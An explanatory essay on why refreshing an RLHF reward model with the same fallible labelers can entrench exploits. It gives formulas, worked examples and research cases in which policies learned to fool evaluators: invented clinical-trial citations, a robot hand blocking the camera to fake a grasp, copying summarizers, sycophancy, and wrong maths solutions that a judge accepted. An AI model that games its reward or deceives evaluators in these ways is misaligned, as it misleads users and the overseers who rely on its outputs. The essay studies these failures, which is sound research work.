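# Why retraining a reward model with the same fallible labelers can entrench an exploit

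## What does refreshing a reward model involve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they like better. A training run produces far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose and use it to score the answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the standard version to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, and calls RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of 2023.

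The *policy* is the model being trained, and the *reward model* scores its answers. A *labeler*, usually a person but sometimes another language model, compares two answers and marks the better one. *Refreshing* a reward model means collecting new comparisons of the policy's current answers and retraining the reward model on those comparisons.

### The training loop

Suppose a user asks whether magnesium tablets help people sleep, and the policy writes two answers. One is that the evidence is thin and the results are mixed. The other is a confident yes that cites a nonexistent clinical trial, with a journal, year and page numbers. The labeler, who has a few minutes and more comparisons to do, doesn't look up the trial and marks the confident answer as better because it seems better supported.

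Labelers do sometimes reward flaws they could easily have caught. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe telling their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and that they should try to reward only honest answers. The crowdworkers still often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking them. The researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

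Next, the developers fit the reward model to a large number of such choices. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the user's prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, and $r(x,A)$ is the score, a single number, that the reward model gives to $A$ as an answer to $x$. The left-hand side is the predicted probability that a labeler picks $A$ over $B$. It depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, labelers should pick $A$ 50% of the time. If $A$ leads by 0.85, they should pick it about 70% of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising $-\log P$ for the chosen answer, summed over all comparisons. The formula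 doesn't take into account whether $A$ is true, so if labelers pick the answer with the invented trial 70% of the time, a well-fitted reward model gives that answer a lead of 0.85.

Now the labelers drop out and the policy trains against the reward model. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Bai and colleagues used about 506,000 prompts at this stage, most of them written by a language model. The policy's goal is to maximise

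$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. The logarithm is large when the policy has become much more likely to give an answer than the reference model was. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, so the subtracted term is called the *KL penalty*. $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Casper and colleagues note that without such a penalty, language models trained this way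 often end up writing nonsense that scores well.

The penalty can be very light. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001 per unit of divergence, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the policy lost less than 0.1 points of score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.1-point lead gives a response a 52.5% chance of being preferred, compared with 50% when scores are equal. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary. A heavier one would hold the policy closer to the reference model, but it would penalize divergence whether or not the output was true. If the reference model already invented a citation now and then, the policy can do so more often without diverging much.

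An invented citation that is rewarded in this way is an *exploit*, a kind of answer that earns high reward without being good by the developer's intended standard. In a single-pass pipeline, training ends here. In a refresh, the developers sample new pairs of answers from the trained policy, show them to labelers, and repeat the process.

### Why developers collect labels again

The reward model learns from labelers' comparisons of answers from an earlier policy. Training then changes the policy, and the better it works, the less the new answers resemble the ones labelers compared. The reward model has to extrapolate when it scores unfamiliar answers, so some scores will be too low and others too high. Scores that are too low do little damage because the policy moves away from those answers, but it moves towards answers whose scores are too high. Measured accuracy gives limited protection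 because developers usually measure it on a fixed set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that the pairs that matter come from the changing policy, and that two reward models with the same average error can push a policy in different directions if their mistakes fall on different pairs.

Bai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by splitting their comparisons into halves and fitting a reward model to each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had found answers that only the first model overrated. They add that the test is not conclusive, since both reward models may fail in the same places. Shared failures are a concern here because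 both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers. If crowdworkers regularly fall for invented citations, both models will reward those citations and their scores will not diverge.

They attributed the problem to a shortage of comparisons among high-scoring answers, so they collected more. Over about five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare answers from their latest policies and mixed the new comparisons with the old. They fitted new reward models, trained new policies and repeated the process roughly weekly, adding some 22,000 comparisons. To check that the gain did not come just from having more data, they trained two policies on datasets of equal size, one containing only early comparisons and the other an even mixture of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that refreshing produces answers crowdworkers like better,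 but it cannot show whether the links in those answers worked, because the same sort of people, working in the same way, supplied the labels and judged the result.

Accounts differ on who started the practice. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits Bai and colleagues with the first use, while *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also lists work from 2020 by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise text. The practice spread quickly. For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta collected labels on over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. It did so because, according to *Llama 2* (2023), a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless it is exposed to the new policy's answers.

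*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeated this loop over 15 generations of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and September 2025. In each cycle, annotators rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are, and the developers fit Bradley-Terry reward models to the rankings and train the next chat model against them. The team filters the pairs for differences in length and number of emojis to keep the reward model from relying on these as shortcuts. Meta can also check its progress without the labels, because its goal is engagement and it can measure how much people use the product after a release. In week-long trials, seven of eight deployed models raised engagement over the baseline. A developer who wants true citations cannot measure their accuracy from usage data.

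### Two gaps between the reward and the truth

Bad scores can have two different origins, and a refresh deals with only one of them. The distinction follows from three rewards that Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set apart. One is what the developer truly wants, such as correctness, which in practice takes experts without a time limit to establish. Another is the rating that an individual person gives under time pressure. The last is the score used in training, which is a cheap imitation of those ratings. Write them as $r^*$, $r_{\text{human}}$ and $r_{\text{train}}$, put them on a common scale, and the total error for any answer splits in two:

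$$r_{\text{train}} - r^* = (r_{\text{train}} - r_{\text{human}}) + (r_{\text{human}} - r^*)$$

We can use *imitation gap* for the difference between the reward model and the labelers' judgement, and *judgement gap* for the difference between the labelers' judgement and the truth.

Some made-up numbers for the magnesium question show how they behave. Take the score of the answer with the invented trial minus the score of the honest answer. Someone who looked the trial up would put this at −2. The labelers, who pick the invented trial 70% of the time, put it at +0.85. The current reward model has seen few answers of this kind and overshoots to +2. The total error is 4 points, of which 1.15 are imitation gap and 2.85 judgement gap. A perfect refresh brings the reward model down to +0.85. That removes more than a quarter of the error, and the policy still earns more for inventing a trial than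 for being honest. (The two gaps can also have opposite signs and offset each other. Closing the imitation gap then makes the total error larger, unless the imitation gap was at least twice the size of the judgement gap.)

It is often impossible to tell from a bad score alone which gap is to blame. Bai and colleagues report a test question about how American presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other is fluent and detailed but gets the number of electors wrong. Their reward models strongly favoured the fluent answer. They suspect an imitation gap, since a person had written the fluent answer and the reward models had trained only on text from language models. They may be right, but a crowdworker in a hurry might also have preferred that answer. In that case, fresh labels on such answers would have confirmed the score; otherwise, they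 would have corrected it.

The argument about refreshes can now be put in three premises:

1. A refresh narrows the imitation gap on the answers that the policy currently gives.
2. If the labelers are unchanged, the refresh does not touch the judgement gap.
3. Training pushes the policy into whatever gap remains.

Repeated refreshes with the same labelers therefore remove the exploits that work only on the reward model and leave the policy with those that also work on the labelers.

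The claim that refreshes narrow the imitation gap has the most direct support, including simulations by Wolf and colleagues in which a larger reward model takes the place of the labeler. But it holds only for the kinds of answers the new comparisons cover. Casper and colleagues point out that features with inflated scores become steadily more common in the feedback data, and that errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing alternatives. If both answers about magnesium cite invented trials, the labeler's choice between them gives no information about whether inventing trials is acceptable.

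The premise about the judgement gap depends on what "the same labelers" means. Labelers are the same here if their knowledge, time, tools and view of the task have not changed, even if the individuals have. A new team with the same instructions and the same three minutes per comparison will accept the invented trial just as the old team did. A member of the old team who now has a search engine and half an hour is a different labeler. Even a person's condition on the day may count. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels systematically, and that the distortion carries through into the reward model. Real projects rarely hold all this fixed. Bai and colleagues mention that their pool of crowdworkers changed along the way and that its quality probably improved, so some of the benefit they saw from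 refreshing may have come from better labelers.

The same labelers can also make more mistakes while their judgement gap stays unchanged. They still respond to a given answer the same way, but if the policy gives more of the answers they misjudge, their error rate rises. The mistakes that matter here are *systematic errors*, which lean the same way each time, because careless slips in both directions tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

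Training may not push the policy into the remaining gap. The policy may find it easier to raise its score by giving better answers, or training may stop before it finds the exploit. The most telling test has no imitation gap, which amounts to a perfect refresh at every step. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran something close to this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a policy to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdict of a smaller language model, averaged over eight votes, as the reward, with no reward model in between. The judge stayed the same throughout. In the baseline without debate, the policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Matching the judge's opinion exactly therefore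 did not prevent the exploit, though accuracy may decline at a different speed with human labelers, since the judge was a small model and the task was mathematics.

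## When have fresh labels removed an exploit, and when have they failed?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for today's method, reports both outcomes. The researchers trained policies to play Atari video games and move simulated robots. At every moment, such a policy chooses a joystick move or a joint movement. Labelers compared clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, rather than written answers. They kept comparing new clips while the policy trained, so the reward model received fresh labels throughout training.

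### Pong and the robot hand

To see whether the later comparisons mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran a version that used only comparisons collected at the start of training. It did poorly. In Pong, a simple table tennis game in which a player scores when the other one misses, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same moves. The researchers' explanation is that a policy gets into new situations as it learns, so the early clips teach the reward model only part of what the game rewards. An untrained player misses constantly and hardly ever scores, so those clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. When the comparisons continued throughout training, the policy matched or came close to one trained on the real game score.

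The endless rallies came from an imitation gap, a difference between the reward model and the labelers' judgement. No other gap was possible in this test, because the labeler was a program that looked up the true score and preferred whichever clip had earned more, so nothing on the screen could fool it. The Pong result is therefore good evidence that refreshing the labels works when they are right, but the test did not include wrong labels.

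Christiano and colleagues also trained policies on human labels, which on most of the games worked about as well as the program's labels or slightly worse. Human labels worked better in the racing game Enduro, because a policy that is still trying moves at random rarely overtakes another car, and people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. They worked much worse in Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of blocks. The policy trained on the program's labels eventually played nearly as well as one trained on the real score, but the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks deduct points for large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints). Torque isn't visible on film, so the researchers dropped the deduction beforehand. That was reasonable,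 but their comparison of human and programmed labels therefore leaves out a flaw that people would have missed every time.

*Learning from human preferences* (2017), the OpenAI post that accompanied the paper, describes a case where people did miss the flaw. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was holding it. The procedure keeps asking people to compare new clips as the policy improves, but this doesn't help if every clip comes from the same camera, because a fake grasp and a real one look alike from there. The method allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a labeler chooses at random, but people who see a convincing fake grasp lean towards the fake instead of choosing at random.

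OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. The same people could now see that the hand was not near the object. This effectively made them different labelers, and ordinary comparisons could then correct the exploit. The post gives no figures for how often people were fooled or how quickly the trick disappeared. OpenAI claims only to have dealt with "this particular problem", and a different trick might have needed a different cue.

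### The summarizers that learned to copy

Two years later, a similar failure occurred with language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers from the data-labeling company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries at a time. In the largest runs they supplied 60,000 labels, many of them on the current policy's summaries. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far.

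These refreshes helped somewhat. For comparison, the researchers trained another policy with the same number of labels, all on summaries from the original language model. When they read its summaries, they found frequent factual errors. Labelers preferred the policy trained with continuing labels on 64% of Reddit posts in the results table (71% in the paper's introduction) and on 65% of news articles.

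But the policy with continuing labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source instead of writing its own. The researchers called it a "smart copier" because it varied what it copied. On Reddit posts, it opened with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time if the post began with something like "hi" or "okay". (The original language model also skipped such openings, so the reward model may not be the reason.) The table below gives the main figures and compares them with those of a trivial summarizer that always copies the first three sentences.

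| Policy trained with 60,000 continuing labels | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| How often it copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Labelers preferred it to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Labelers preferred it to the first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 the researchers checked | 26 | 29 |

Ziegler and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, since a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries produced accurate summaries for only 8 of 30 Reddit posts and 19 of 30 news articles. The other is that the labelers may have been following their instructions, which told them to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying.

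This doesn't explain why labelers so strongly preferred copied text to summaries that people had written. The other reading is that labelers had found a shortcut. Spotting sentences copied from the article takes a moment, while checking a paraphrase takes much longer, so a labeler who looks mainly for copying can work fast. The researchers concluded that the labelers were not evaluating the quality the policy was supposed to learn. They say they failed to catch this because labeling during training made quality control harder. By the time they identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's choices.

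Either way, another refresh would not have helped, because each new batch of labels came from people who approved of copying. With the robot hand, the fake grasp worked because people couldn't see the flaw. Here, the labelers easily saw the copying, but they didn't count it as a flaw, or even took it as a sign of quality. A judgement gap (the difference between the labelers' judgement and the developer's standard) can therefore exist even when the labelers see everything relevant.

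In the follow-up project, much of the same team changed how it worked with labelers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected labels in large batches between training runs, which gave them time to check the work. New labelers went through paid training, which immediately showed them, for some comparisons, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They then answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, sometimes discussed disagreements by video call, and fired the labelers who did worst.

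They also changed the task so that labelers read each summary alone and wrote down what it seemed to mean before seeing the original post. Someone who has just read the post will fill in whatever a vague summary leaves out, often without noticing. A labeler who hasn't read it can't do this, so the ambiguity becomes apparent. Like the white lines in the robot's scene, this step reveals a flaw that the usual view hides.

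Labelers in the new project agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another, an improvement on the earlier project. Ziegler and colleagues had agreed with their labelers on 46% of Reddit comparisons and with one another on about 60%. In the new project, the figures on a test set were 77% and 73%. The percentages aren't directly comparable between projects, because the earlier labelers chose among four summaries and the later ones between two, so guessing would score 25% in one and 50% in the other.

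The 77% comes from fairly easy comparisons between summaries by a small model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% for the whole training set. The figure fell to about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries by the same trained policy. A refresh depends heavily on comparisons like these. The researchers also agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on them, although agreement rose to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons.

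The 2020 labelers also judged copying differently, at least on Reddit. The 2019 labelers had preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but simple copying methods did poorly with the 2020 labelers. On news articles, however, the 2020 labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked these judgements by hand. Some of the 2019 labels that had looked like mistakes were therefore probably fair, because the reference summaries were bad.

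It is hard to say how much of the change was due to the labelers, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models, filtered the Reddit posts, and kept only human-written summaries of a certain length. Nobody ran the new models with the old labelers. Still, larger models and more labels would not by themselves have made copying less attractive to labelers who liked it.

### When the score rises and approval falls

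Stiennon and colleagues also recorded a failure that their labelers could see. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, some with a heavy KL penalty (which holds the policy close to its starting point) and some with a light one. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little training against the reward model improved the summaries. With more training, the labelers' approval fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries it scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least.

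This is *over-optimization*, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score after the quality that the score should track has begun to fall. In this experiment, quality was measured by the labelers' approval, so the error was in how the reward model imitated them. Labelers disliked the summaries, and their labels on those summaries would have recorded that.

Studying the effect with people is expensive because every point on the curve needs new comparisons. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose preferences counted as correct, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Wolf and colleagues cite the 2022 findings that over-optimization was milder when the imitating model was larger or had more training data, and that the size of the policy didn't change the shape of the curve. Those experiments covered a single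 round of training.

Wolf and colleagues extended the set-up to four rounds to test the effect of refreshing the labels. In each round, the current policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the labeler and marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these labels, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others, and then trained the policy against it under a very light KL penalty. During policy training, they repeatedly used both reward models to score the policy's answers to 2,000 other instructions. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one setting with four.

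Over-optimization became less severe with each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, and fell below zero at a KL divergence of about 200. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive even beyond that divergence. The improvements shrank after about three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained in every setting.

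Averages understate what remained, because they can miss disagreement about the few highest-scoring answers, which training steers the policy toward. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores from the small and large reward models, after putting both on the same scale. In each round, the distributions first moved closer together, then apart as the policy moved far from its starting point. They diverged fastest in the first round.

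Wolf and colleagues tried training each new reward model on only the latest labels, on a sample from all rounds that was no larger than a single round's data, and on all the labels pooled together. Pooling worked best, though each round of reward-model training then takes more compute than the last. The fixed-size sample was only slightly better than the latest labels alone, so pooling probably helped mostly by providing more data.

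They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters. With the smaller reward models, this did not clearly improve on using the newest one. With the larger ones, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did nearly as well as pooling.

The choice most relevant to entrenchment was where the policy started each round. The safest option was to go back to the original model, from before any training against a reward model, and train it against the new reward model. Policies that continued from the latest policy over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that learned from the same mixture of data but restarted from the original model improved every round.

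Better labels alone may not undo the damage, because they correct the reward model but leave the policy with the habits it learned from the old one. Wolf and colleagues blame a loss of variety: after long training, the policy gives such similar answers that the new reward model has few better ones to reinforce. Starting each round from a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point brought steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. This kind of entrenchment can happen even without a fallible labeler, and the simple remedy is to retrain from the original model, if the developer still has it and has the resources to retrain.

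### Why these simulations cannot test hidden flaws

In this experiment, the large reward model supplies the labels and also provides the gold score, which is used to measure whether the policy has really improved. Suppose it gives higher scores to answers that cite invented clinical trials. The small reward model will learn to do the same, and the policy will invent more trials. The gold score will rise, so the exploit will look like an improvement on the graph.

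The experiment treats the labeler's judgement as the truth, so there is no judgement gap, and fresh labels can reduce any error the experiment finds. This is a sensible way to study imitation, and Wolf and colleagues describe the large model as an approximation of human labelers. But their result cannot show that fresh labels bring a policy closer to what a developer wants when the labelers are wrong. Testing that would require a second judge that is more accurate than the labeler and scores the answers without supplying labels. The Pong test has the same limitation, because the program that chose between clips used the game's own score.

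A piece of theory in the same paper shows why it would be a mistake to take a settled reward model for a correct one. Wolf and colleagues relate repeated refreshing to *performative prediction*, the study of predictive models that change the data they will later have to predict. A reward model does this because the policy trains against it and then produces different answers. They call a reward model with parameters $\phi_{PS}$ *performatively stable* if

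$$\phi_{PS} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi_{PS})}\left[\,\ell(x,y;\phi)\,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\phi_{PS})$ is the distribution of prompts and answers after a policy trains against this reward model, and $\ell$ is the reward model's prediction error on the labels. If developers train a policy against a stable reward model, collect labels on the policy's answers and refit the reward model, they get the same reward model back.

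Repeated retraining is certain to converge quickly on such a point under some conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model leads to only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, so quick convergence isn't guaranteed. For hidden flaws, it matters more that $\ell$ measures agreement with the labels. If labelers reliably prefer invented trials, a reward model that gives high scores to invented trials can be perfectly stable. If the scores stopped changing from one refresh to the next, developers would learn that the reward model matches the labelers' preferences, but not whether the labelers were right.

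### Biases that most labelers do not share

Real reward models have faults that people would correct if asked. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model gave more weight to length than people did. They had labelers make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

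*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences more systematically. It examined five features of answers: length, list formatting, technical jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. These features often occur together in ordinary data. Longer answers, for example, are more likely to contain lists. To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen that feature and leave the rest alone. They then had it reverse the change, so that both versions in the final pair had been through the rewriting process. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

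Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half. The features correlated slightly negatively with human preference, at −0.12 on average, but positively with the reward models' preference, at +0.36. A policy trained against these reward models could raise its score by being vague, even though most people would not have liked the result.

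For exploits like this, fresh labels should help. If the policy starts giving vague answers and labelers compare them with specific ones, most labels will favour the specific answer, and the retrained reward model should learn to favour it too. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this directly, because their remedy used no new human labels. They took existing comparisons in which neither answer had a feature such as vagueness, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other answer. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

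Labels on a policy's ordinary answers might work less well than labels on these matched pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the four reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that people notice a feature more easily when it is the main difference between two answers. In ordinary comparisons, the answers also differ in other ways, and one full of technical terms may be better informed. The same feature can therefore look like a fault in matched pairs but a slight advantage in ordinary comparisons. The annotators' care may matter too. In the studies of jargon, length, lists and sycophancy, each person judged at most three pairs and had to justify every choice in writing, whereas a labeler on a normal shift may work through hundreds of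 comparisons.

In the training data, annotators had picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers used one. In the matched pairs, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, so fresh labels would leave that preference roughly unchanged. A developer who thinks that chatbots use too many bullet points would have to change what the labelers look for.

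Sycophancy is a harder case because people chose the sycophantic answer in about half of the pairs. The reward models chose it somewhat less often. The artificial comparisons pushed them further away from flattery, and their disagreement with the human majority rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this as overcorrection, which is fair if the human majority is the standard. A developer who wants no flattery would call it progress, and fresh labels from the same people would tend to undo it. Replacing the people with language models might make the sycophancy worse, since the three commercial models that the researchers tested as judges, all from early 2025 or before, picked the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time.

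## Why do more labels not correct a flaw the labelers miss?

Some labeling mistakes stop mattering when developers collect more labels. A labeler may press the wrong button, misread a sentence or guess when undecided, and these mistakes are about equally likely to favour either answer. They make each label less informative, but they never make the flawed answer the favourite. Suppose labelers prefer the sound answer in 90% of comparisons when they are attentive, but choose at random in one comparison out of ten. The sound answer then wins 86% of the time, and its lead in score under the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 2.2 to 1.8. Even if labelers guessed nine times out of ten, the sound answer would still win 54% of the time, and developers could detect that small majority with enough labels.

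A systematic error shifts the average preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a formula for the shift. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from people whose condition raises their probability of picking a certain kind of answer by $\delta$, the overall preference for that kind of answer rises from $p_0$ to $p_0 + f\delta$. For example, if exhausted labelers supply a fifth of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a soothing reply, a soothing reply that would have won half its comparisons wins 53%. A well-fitted reward model then scores it about 0.12 higher than its competitor. The shift doesn't depend on the number of labels, so this lead is the same with a million labels as with a thousand.

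Labelers who share an employer and a schedule may also judge alike, which is a separate problem. As an illustration, if a thousand labelers work in groups of 200 and their judgments have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they supply only as much information as 48 independent labelers. Hiring more widely would make the estimate of the average opinion more precise, but it would remove the bias only if the new labelers didn't share it. The paper notes that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF labelers.

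Some evidence suggests that labeling errors in real data lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets. If the inconsistency had been random, the averages should have stayed about the same. Instead, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't establish which verdicts were right, since there is no set of correct answers about harm to check them against.

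Textbooks recommend different remedies for the two gaps. In a table of common errors in preference data, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests iterative data collection and adversarial prompts for a policy that starts producing unusual answers. For labelers who prefer a fluent wrong answer, it suggests fact-checking, expert labels and retrieval grounding (tying answers to documents that someone can look up). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that biases such as sycophancy often fall outside the criteria a developer would think to give labelers. Labelers can then pass the bias on even if they follow their instructions perfectly.

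### How often must labelers notice the flaw?

A made-up example shows where the line falls. Every comparison sets a sound answer about magnesium against one that cites an invented trial. A labeler notices the invention with probability $d$, the detection rate, and then always picks the sound answer. A labeler who doesn't notice picks the flawed answer with probability $q$, because it seems better supported. The flawed answer therefore wins with probability $(1-d)q$, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly gives it a lead equal to the log-odds of that number:

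$$\Delta r = \log \frac{(1-d)\,q}{1-(1-d)\,q}$$

With $q = 0.8$, the results are as follows.

| Detection rate $d$ | Flawed answer wins | Its lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | +1.39 |
| 0.2 | 64% | +0.58 |
| 0.375 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 0.8 | 16% | −1.66 |

The sign changes at $d = 0.375$. Labelers who miss half of the invented trials ($d = 0.5$) choose the flawed answer in two comparisons out of five, but the reward model still learns to penalize invented trials. Fresh labels can therefore correct an exploit even when the labelers are quite fallible, which may be why refreshing works as often as it does.

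At a detection rate of 0.2, additional labels make matters worse by giving the developer a more precise estimate of the labelers' mistaken preference. With 100 labels, the standard error of the flawed answer's 64% share is 0.048, and a 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from about 0.2 to 1.0. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.0048 and the interval narrows to between 0.53 and 0.62. More labels also reduce the chance that a majority happens to favour the sound answer, from about 11% with ten labels to less than 1% with 100.

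Majority voting, a common precaution, can also make the problem worse. Suppose three people label each pair independently and the developer keeps the majority's choice. At a detection rate of 0.5, voting lowers the flawed answer's share from 40% to 35%, but at 0.2 it raises that share from 64% to 70%. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result on majority votes. A group is more accurate than its members when each member is more likely right than wrong, and less accurate when each is more likely wrong.

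Agreement between labelers doesn't reveal the flaw either. Two of these labelers agree on 52% of pairs when they catch half of the invented trials, and on 68% when they catch none. For the same reason, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that quality checks based on agreement won't remove a bias that labelers share.

The threshold of 0.375 equals $1 - \frac{1}{2q}$ at $q = 0.8$, where $q$ is how often labelers who miss the flaw prefer the flawed answer. If $q$ is 0.6, labelers need to catch only 17% of the flaws. If $q$ is 1, they need to catch half. The threshold can also go higher because labelers who notice a flaw don't always mind it, as with the summarizers that copied whole sentences. If labelers pick the sound answer only 70% of the time after noticing the invention, and $q$ is still 0.8, they need to notice it in 60% of cases rather than 37.5%. How often labelers notice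 real flaws has to be measured.

### When some examples of a flaw are easier to spot than others

The example treats every invented trial as equally hard to spot. In reality, one answer may cite a plausible journal and another the "Journal of Sleepy Minerals". Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when pairs differ. They study answers that agree with a user's false belief, but the same algebra covers any feature that an answer either has or lacks. For a prompt $x$, let $y_1$ be an answer with the flaw and $y_0$ one without it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their measure of labeler bias is the average log-odds over all such pairs:

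$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

If the labelers' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the developer has unlimited data, flawed answers score higher on average exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. If the model fits only approximately, this still holds if the bias is large enough relative to the fitting error. Only *mixed pairs*, in which one answer has the flaw and the other doesn't, count toward the average. When all mixed pairs are alike, $B(x)$ equals the log-odds in the table above.

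Shapira and colleagues point out that flawed answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose there are ten equally common versions of an invented trial. Labelers prefer each of the first nine to the sound answer 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Flawed answers then win 54% of the comparisons. But the first nine each score only 0.41 points above the sound answer, while the absurd one scores 4.6 points below it, so flawed answers score 0.09 points lower on average.

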